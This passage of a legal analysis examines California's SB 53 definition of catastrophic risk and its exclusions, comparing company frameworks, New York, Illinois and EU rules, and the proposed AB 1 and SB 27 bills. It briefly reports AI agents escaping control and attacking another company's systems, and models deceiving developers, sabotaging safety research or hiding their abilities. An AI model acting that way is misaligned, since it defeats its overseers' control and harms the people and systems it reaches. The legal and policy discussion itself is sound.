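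Meta also treats loss of control more broadly than SB 53 does. It tries to prevent any loss of its ability to test or monitor a model, because it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the developer can foresee an incident that reaches the harm threshold.

The framework that xAI (2025) published on December 31 comes closest to the statutory term. It covers risks of malicious use and loss of control, which include but aren't limited to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The statutory definition includes the exclusions, but the framework's wider scope leaves xAI free to assess excluded risks too. xAI (2026) described the subject simply as "significant risks" in the introduction to a later version, effective June 30.

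### How the companies compare their models with other sources

Four of these companies make comparisons that resemble the public-information exclusion, though none is known to rely on it openly. xAI (2025) made the earliest one in a policy of August 20, 2025, before SB 53 became law. The policy made an exception to xAI's safeguards for information that people could already get easily.

| Company | What it compares the model with | How this differs from the exclusion |
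|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For novices making known biological or chemical threats, unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | A method first published in 2023 could count as something the model adds, although SB 53 would treat it as public |
| Google | For misuse, a world without generative AI | Google measures additional expected harm, not whether particular information is public |
| Meta | What the same attacker could do at the same scale and cost without general-purpose AI | Making a public method much cheaper can count as a new danger |
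| xAI | Information that is "readily and easily available", including by internet search | A document in one obscure archive would probably not qualify, but might be public under SB 53 |

A low score on a company's own scale doesn't mean that an exclusion applies. OpenAI's lowest CBRN tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over search engines or only minor help to experts. Its examples include collecting public information and troubleshooting common failures. OpenAI may be right that these abilities pose little risk, but the exclusion may still not cover them, because a collection of scattered facts or advice on one user's failed experiment can present information in a new form.

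Google also considers rival models when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk of misuse. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to materially increase risk. SB 53 bars comparison with other models when a developer decides whether information is already public, but not when it decides whether to release a model. A large developer could therefore release a model partly because a rival's is just as dangerous, but it would still have to summarize its risk assessment.

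### Misleading statements and the good-faith defense

A developer that misjudges an exclusion can make a false public statement. Suppose a developer announces that its model "poses no catastrophic biological risk" because it considers the model's step-by-step coaching public information. A court later decides that the coaching differs in form from what is public and that the risk was catastrophic. The statement was false, but SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements doesn't apply if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

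Because the exclusion's key words are undefined, a company that took legal advice and searched carefully for public sources would have a strong defense that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that never looked for a public source would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. If a company's own testers had reported that they couldn't find one, its good faith would be in doubt too.

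The good-faith defense covers only the statement. If the risk was catastrophic, a large developer's transparency report should also have summarized its assessment of that risk, and SB 53 has no good-faith exception for a missing summary. An honest mistake might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

The exclusions also narrow the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company falsely claimed that its model refuses to repeat published poison recipes, it could argue that the claim wasn't "about catastrophic risk" because the public-information exclusion covers the risk from those recipes. A large developer might still be liable if its framework promised those refusals, since the ban separately covers false statements about following the framework. The state could also use California's older laws against deceptive business practices.

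### Enforcement so far

No known enforcement action or public accusation under SB 53 has depended on the definition of catastrophic risk or its exclusions. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by not following its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

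OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model couldn't do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear.

OpenAI isn't reported to have argued that the safeguards concerned a risk outside SB 53's definition. The argument would have been weak, because the safeguards were meant to stop a model from going rogue, and that definition lists evading control. Three months later, OpenAI named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework, so a similar accusation would now probably have to rely on that document. The timing doesn't prove that the accusation led to the change.

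The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Its November lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents relies on laws other than SB 53.

ARI expected enforcement of SB 53 to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A wrongly excluded risk is especially hard for outsiders to notice. The Midas Project could compare a released model with a published promise, but if a company never mentions a risk, often only its employees will know that the company considered and excluded it.

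### Employees who aren't sure whether an exclusion applies

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. An older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects other employees when they report a violation of any law, including SB 53.

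The Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of models below the compute threshold among the September 2025 changes that narrowed the bill, and the drafters may have forgotten to update the whistleblower rules to match. Or they may have wanted employees to be free to warn about smaller models. The three exclusions apply either way.

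The Labor Code also defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, including property damage from stolen or altered model weights. That definition affects who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of a company's safety team.

SB 53 protects a covered employee from retaliation if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals such a danger or a violation of the act. The act doesn't define the phrase. It most likely means that a reasonable person who knew the same facts could reach the same conclusion, so the employee doesn't have to prove that no exclusion applies.

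Suppose a tester sees a model correct a user's failed attempt to make a nerve agent, and a manager dismisses the risk because "it's all on the internet". The tester searches and finds the general principles but not the corrections. The tester probably has reasonable cause to believe that the public-information exclusion doesn't apply, even if a court later decides that it does. If the tester had found a manual with the same corrections, the claim to protection would be much weaker.

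The tester must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger could reach the harm threshold. The Institute for Law & AI worried that this requirement would discourage reports, because employees can rarely calculate how much harm a new risk might cause. It also noted that a danger expected to kill 49 people would seem not to qualify.

The standard for reports inside the company is lower. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe "in good faith" that there is a danger from a catastrophic risk or that a violation has occurred. A tester who sincerely but unreasonably doubts that an exclusion applies can therefore use this channel. But the Institute for Law & AI warned that if managers identify and punish the tester, the tester has no claim under SB 53's retaliation rule. Meta's framework promises to protect any employee who reports a breach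 of the framework in good faith.

An employee who has a claim can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The maximum for a large developer's other violations is 100 times as high. These rules generally don't protect contractors who test models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

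### Lawsuits over excluded harm

A developer can still be liable under other laws for a harm that SB 53 excludes. Under section 5, SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. If a poisoner kills 60 people with a recipe that a model copied from a public manual, the developer had no duty under SB 53 to assess that risk, but the victims' families can still sue the developer for negligence.

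The families might not win. The developer would argue that the model made no difference because the poisoner could have used the manual instead. The manual's availability, which excluded the risk under SB 53, would then become an argument about causation. The families could answer that the poisoner would never have found the manual alone, which could matter a great deal to a jury even though it is irrelevant to the exclusion.

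The exclusion can also make the families' case harder to prove. A written assessment would help show that the developer foresaw the danger, but a developer that relied on the exclusion may never have written one. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. If the exclusion applies, omitting the assessment wasn't a violation, so the families can't base that presumption on it. Even for a catastrophic risk, they would have trouble using the presumption because they would have to show that the missing assessment caused the deaths.

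Other lawsuits, such as California's suit against OpenAI, don't depend on SB 53's harm threshold either. A single injured person can sue, and so can a company that loses $10 million in a human-directed cyberattack.

Congress could take away some of these remedies by overriding state law. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a federal definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, but opposed giving developers immunity from state-law claims just for complying with federal rules.

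## How New York, Illinois, the EU and newer California bills draw the same lines

New York has adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions, and Illinois may have done the same. The European Union regulates many of the same companies but uses a looser concept, "systemic risk", which has no exclusion for public information and no condition about human oversight. A developer that sells a model in all these places may therefore have to assess a risk under EU law that it can ignore under the state laws.

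### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. In November 2025, ARI argued that it was the better model for a federal law because it required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 with amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Gluck's chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, calls the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk "identical" and lists no ban on releasing dangerous models.

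The amendments also changed the causal link. The earlier bill counted harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the person's conduct was a foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities. The second test could have excluded most weapons assistance, since any given chatbot user is unlikely to build a weapon. The amended act replaces both tests with California's "materially contribute" standard.

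That history could lead courts in the two states to read the same words differently. A New York court might infer that legislators who deleted "substantial factor" wanted a test that was easier to satisfy. California's Legislature made no such deletion, and the substantial-factor test remains the most likely reading there.

Gluck's chart is a poor guide to exact wording. Its paraphrase of the public-information exclusion refers to "another source" and omits SB 53's phrase "other than a foundation model". A developer that relied on the chart could conclude that a rival's chatbot counts as a public source, which is wrong in California and, if the definitions are identical, in New York too.

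Differences outside the definition can also affect what a law covers. New York's act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it probably doesn't cover a secret model that never leaves a California laboratory. It also exempts universities' academic research.

New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter too. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face under a law like New York's, and the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report a July 20 discovery by July 23 instead of August 4. But according to Gluck, New York covers the same kinds of incident as SB 53, so the shorter deadline doesn't help with events outside them. Gluck also says New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased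 risk, which may only be a paraphrase of SB 53's rule about deception that "demonstrates" such an increase.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 3261, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, clearly drew on SB 53. Its definitions of "affiliate" and "artificial intelligence model" match SB 53's word for word, and its definition of "catastrophic risk" opens the same way. However, SB 3261 may not be the bill that became law. Illinois has California's harm threshold, oversight condition and exclusions only if the enacted text also follows the rest of SB 53's definition.

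A shared definition lets developers use one assessment for several states. It also puts the same gaps in each state's law and gives extra weight to the first interpretation by a court or regulator. If a New York court ruled first on "substantially similar form", its ruling wouldn't bind a California judge, but it would probably be the only one available.

### How the EU defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society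 as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model into hundreds of products that other companies build on it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must then assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a developer to follow its own framework and disclose what it does.

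The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, so the list is open-ended, unlike SB 53's list of conduct.

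| | SB 53 and New York's amended act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | No number; a "significant impact" on the EU market |
| Causal link | The developer's work must "materially contribute" to the harm | The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities; for weapons and cyberattacks, the code refers to "enabling" them |
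| Public information | Excluded if public in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model | No exclusion; it affects how much danger the model adds |
| Government activity | Excludes lawful activity of the US federal government | Excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes |
| Other software | Excluded if the model did not materially contribute | No exclusion; the code treats access to tools and interaction with other AI systems as sources of risk |
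| Human oversight | Cyberattacks and the listed crimes count only without meaningful oversight | A factor in the assessment, not a condition |

The EU's definition has no single-incident rule, which matters when harm is spread across many people. The automated telephone scam against 100,000 people may fail SB 53's single-incident test, but under the EU's definition the developer would consider the whole campaign. The developer could still argue that fraud isn't one of the four listed risks, or that much older models can run the same scam, but it couldn't exclude the scam on the grounds that each victim's loss was a separate incident.

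Some risks covered by the EU's AI Act have no counterpart in SB 53. For example, a model that helped a government agency track millions of people might not injure anyone or destroy anything, but it could threaten fundamental rights on a scale that the Act covers, unless the exclusion for national security applied.

### Public information as evidence

Public availability can reduce a risk under EU law, but it doesn't remove it. If a model explains a toxin as a standard textbook would, the danger is hardly "specific to" the most advanced capabilities, because a much weaker model could give the same explanation. For weapons, the assessment under the code focuses on whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to an attack or significantly increases the damage an attacker can do. Good public instructions will already have lowered those barriers. Signatories must also gather evidence from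 outside model testing, including through web searches and literature reviews.

Suppose a model can produce a complete plan for making a nerve agent, and a manual in one obscure public archive contains the same plan. In California, the developer has a strong argument that the exclusion covers all the risk from that information, because it is already public in a similar form. In the EU, the developer would have to consider how many attackers would find the archive. If almost none would, the model makes the attack much easier despite the manual.

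If the same facts are scattered across sixty papers, a developer in California has to argue about whether the model's synthesis has a new form. That argument is unnecessary under the EU rules, where the test is how much expertise and time the model saves an attacker. This is closer to the marginal-risk standard that California's own working group recommended. The answer is less certain, though, because a developer can't settle the question by citing a document, and two careful developers may disagree about what counts as "significantly" lowering a barrier.

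The EU rules also leave more room than SB 53 for comparison with other models. Under the code, a signatory can skip independent evaluation of a model if that model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another that has already been through a full assessment. The signatory must know the other model well, so a competitor's closed chatbot would rarely qualify. The comparison can reduce the testing required, but it doesn't change which risks count.

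### Military use and civilian government

The AI Act's government exclusion is narrower than SB 53's in some ways and wider in others. Article 2 limits this exclusion to AI systems that people market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", but applies it "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A private contractor running a military system therefore gets the same treatment as an army, whereas SB 53 leaves that question open. The EU exclusion also doesn't depend on whether the operation is lawful, so the AI Act wouldn't apply to a purely military system even if a court later found its use unlawful.

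The EU gives civilian agencies no such exclusion. A model that opened a dam's gates would be treated the same whether the operator was a ministry or a private utility. Under SB 53, a developer could at least argue that the flood risk at Shasta Dam falls outside the definition of "catastrophic risk" because the federal government lawfully operates the dam.

The word "exclusively" limits the EU exclusion further. If a developer sells one general-purpose model to both the public and a defense ministry, the ministry's use doesn't free the developer from assessing the model. A model built only for the ministry is harder to classify, because Article 2 refers to AI "systems" while the systemic-risk duties apply to "models". But the Act leaves national security to the member states, so a court would probably not apply those duties to such a model.

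### Who can change California's definition

Only the Legislature, or voters through a ballot initiative, can add, remove or reword an exclusion in SB 53. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the act's definitions of models and developers, and the department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. It must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. It does not have to compare California's exclusions with those of other jurisdictions.

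The department could comment on "catastrophic risk" anyway, but legislators would not have to respond. ARI criticized SB 53 for lacking "updateability" and wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards.

OES's limited rulemaking power lets it designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to California's rules or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead. If Congress required reports of every serious cyberattack involving a frontier model, a developer that chose this route would have to report attacks that SB 53 leaves out. But OES couldn't use this power to rewrite the definition for everyone else, and the power doesn't affect risk assessments.

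New York gave its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, wider powers to make rules. The department might explain what "materially contribute" means or how to compare a model's answer with a public document, but it would have a weak legal case for removing an exclusion the legislature enacted. No California agency has a similar power over the term, so companies there must wait for a lawsuit or a new statute to clarify it.

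### The recommendations of November 2026

Newsom's September executive order asked for advice on strengthening the state's AI laws, and the Government Operations Agency delivered it in November. Its advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended that:

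- the state set baseline safety standards, instead of leaving them to companies
- independent testers check models during training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of safety incident and have verified ways to shut their models down
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

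The exclusions don't appear in the governor's summary, but under the recommendations the definition of catastrophic risk would matter much more if legislators used the same term for the new powers. Today, a developer that wrongly relies on an exclusion leaves a gap in its documents. If the state could order a shutdown only because of a catastrophic risk, the developer could wrongly invoke the same exclusion as a defense against the order.

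### AB 1 and SB 27

Two bills from December 7, 2026 would carry out these recommendations and go beyond them in places. AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would revise SB 53 itself. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarizes the main changes:

- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.
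- The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers.
- "Large" would mean spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of having revenue above $500 million.
- OES could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one.

AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published the day after the bill appeared. The EU uses the same threshold, and its code of practice lists self-improvement among the ways people could lose control of a model.

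So AB 1 reopens the definition of catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the bill keeps, narrows or drops each of the three exclusions, because Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions none of them. If all three stay, they would hardly affect the new item on self-improvement, because a model that designs its successor isn't repeating public information and its contribution is plainly material. The federal-activity exclusion could still matter if a federal laboratory lawfully ran such a project.

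The embedded evaluators might do more to limit the effect of the exclusions than new wording would. An evaluator with access to a company's tests could notice that nobody had assessed an excluded risk and ask why. How much this helped would depend on what the evaluators could see and whom they could tell.

AB 1's effect on incident reporting is clearer. The bill would expand the reporting duty to cover loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt in those, so AB 1 must relax SB 53's injury requirement or add another kind of incident. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have one hour to tell an authority instead of 24.

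This change would make the exclusions less important for reporting, because they don't apply to the existing rule on loss of control. If AB 1 keeps that structure and drops the injury requirement, a developer would have to report an agent that broke out of a federal agency's network, even if the agency's work counted as lawful activity under the definition. A contract with the agency might still conflict with the duty to report.

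SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would instead limit how fast developers can use AI to build stronger AI. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety research and advancing their models, and independent evaluators would check the figures. OES could restrict the deployment of frontier models. Mowshowitz adds that the bill has proportional limits on computing power for AI research, minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before developers can use new models for AI research.

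SB 27 also has provisions on what counts as a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, so it could change the exclusions. Neither White's account nor Mowshowitz's outline of the bill's main terms indicates that it does. The exclusions matter less to the bill's central idea, a cap on computing power, because the cap applies to a developer whether the feared harm would come from public information, federal activity or anything else.

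Neither bill will change the law soon. Regular legislative work begins on January 4, 2027, and an ordinary California bill passed that year would take effect on January 1, 2028. Legislators can make a bill effective immediately, but usually only with a two-thirds vote. Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign either bill.

### Arguments over the bills

Bauer-Kahan's main argument for AB 1 is that most of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them, so the public has no assurance of hearing about the next one. This is a strong argument for wider incident reporting, but it supports changing the exclusions less directly, because the injury requirement, rather than an exclusion, kept most of these events out of the reporting rules.

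At a press conference for SB 27, Senator Josh Becker argued that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it" and that competition pushes companies past safety checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said there that developers know of basic safety practices but largely don't use them because nobody wants to fall behind. If Adler is right, disclosure alone won't solve the problem, because a company can describe its risks accurately and still take them to keep up with its rivals.

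Attorney General Rob Bonta supports both bills. Mowshowitz also endorsed them, but he considered SB 27 much more aggressive and wrote that a year earlier he would not have endorsed it because of the risk of clumsy or excessive limits. The commentator known as Roon liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27, partly because it might cap the fraction of computing power that goes to AI research. A company could respond to such a cap by relabeling research, or by building more data centers so that the same fraction allowed more research.

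Mowshowitz also expected opponents to say that the bills favor the large laboratories because only they can afford to comply, and replied that the main restrictions fall on those laboratories. This reply fits SB 27's limits better than AB 1's lower compute threshold, which covers more companies, although AB 1 reserves its strongest requirements for the biggest spenders.

### A human-directed attack with $2 billion in damage

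Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a company that runs ports in Oakland, New York and Rotterdam. The model finds a security flaw, writes the malicious code and proposes each step. The criminal reads every proposal, approving some and rejecting others. The attack destroys $2 billion worth of cranes, control systems and data in one night but injures nobody.

In California the damage is twice the threshold, the attack is a single incident and the model's contribution is material. None of the exclusions applies. The attack still falls outside the definition, because a person supervised the model in a meaningful way. The developer doesn't have to report it to OES either, since nobody was injured, no one stole the model's weights and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. (SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because ports are critical infrastructure.)

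If New York's amended act uses the same definition as California's, it also excludes the attack, and the developer has nothing to report under the 72-hour deadline. Illinois would also exclude the attack if its law copied the oversight condition.

The EU rules cover this danger even when a criminal supervises the model. Signatories of the code must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model helps people carry out large, sophisticated cyberattacks. The attack is probably also a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, whether an AI system causes them directly or indirectly. Under the code, signatories must first report such a disruption within two days and other serious harm to property within 15 days.

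AB 1 would change the result in California only if it altered the oversight condition or added such attacks to the list of reportable incidents. The expansion Bauer-Kahan describes concerns loss of control, and here the criminal had control throughout. SB 27 might slow the development of the next model capable of such an attack, or let OES restrict its deployment, but the descriptions of the bill include no duty that a single human-directed attack would trigger.

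If the criminal had approved every step without reading it, the supervision would probably not have been meaningful. The same $2 billion attack would then meet the definition in California and New York, and the developers there would have to report it. The developer's duties in the EU would not change.
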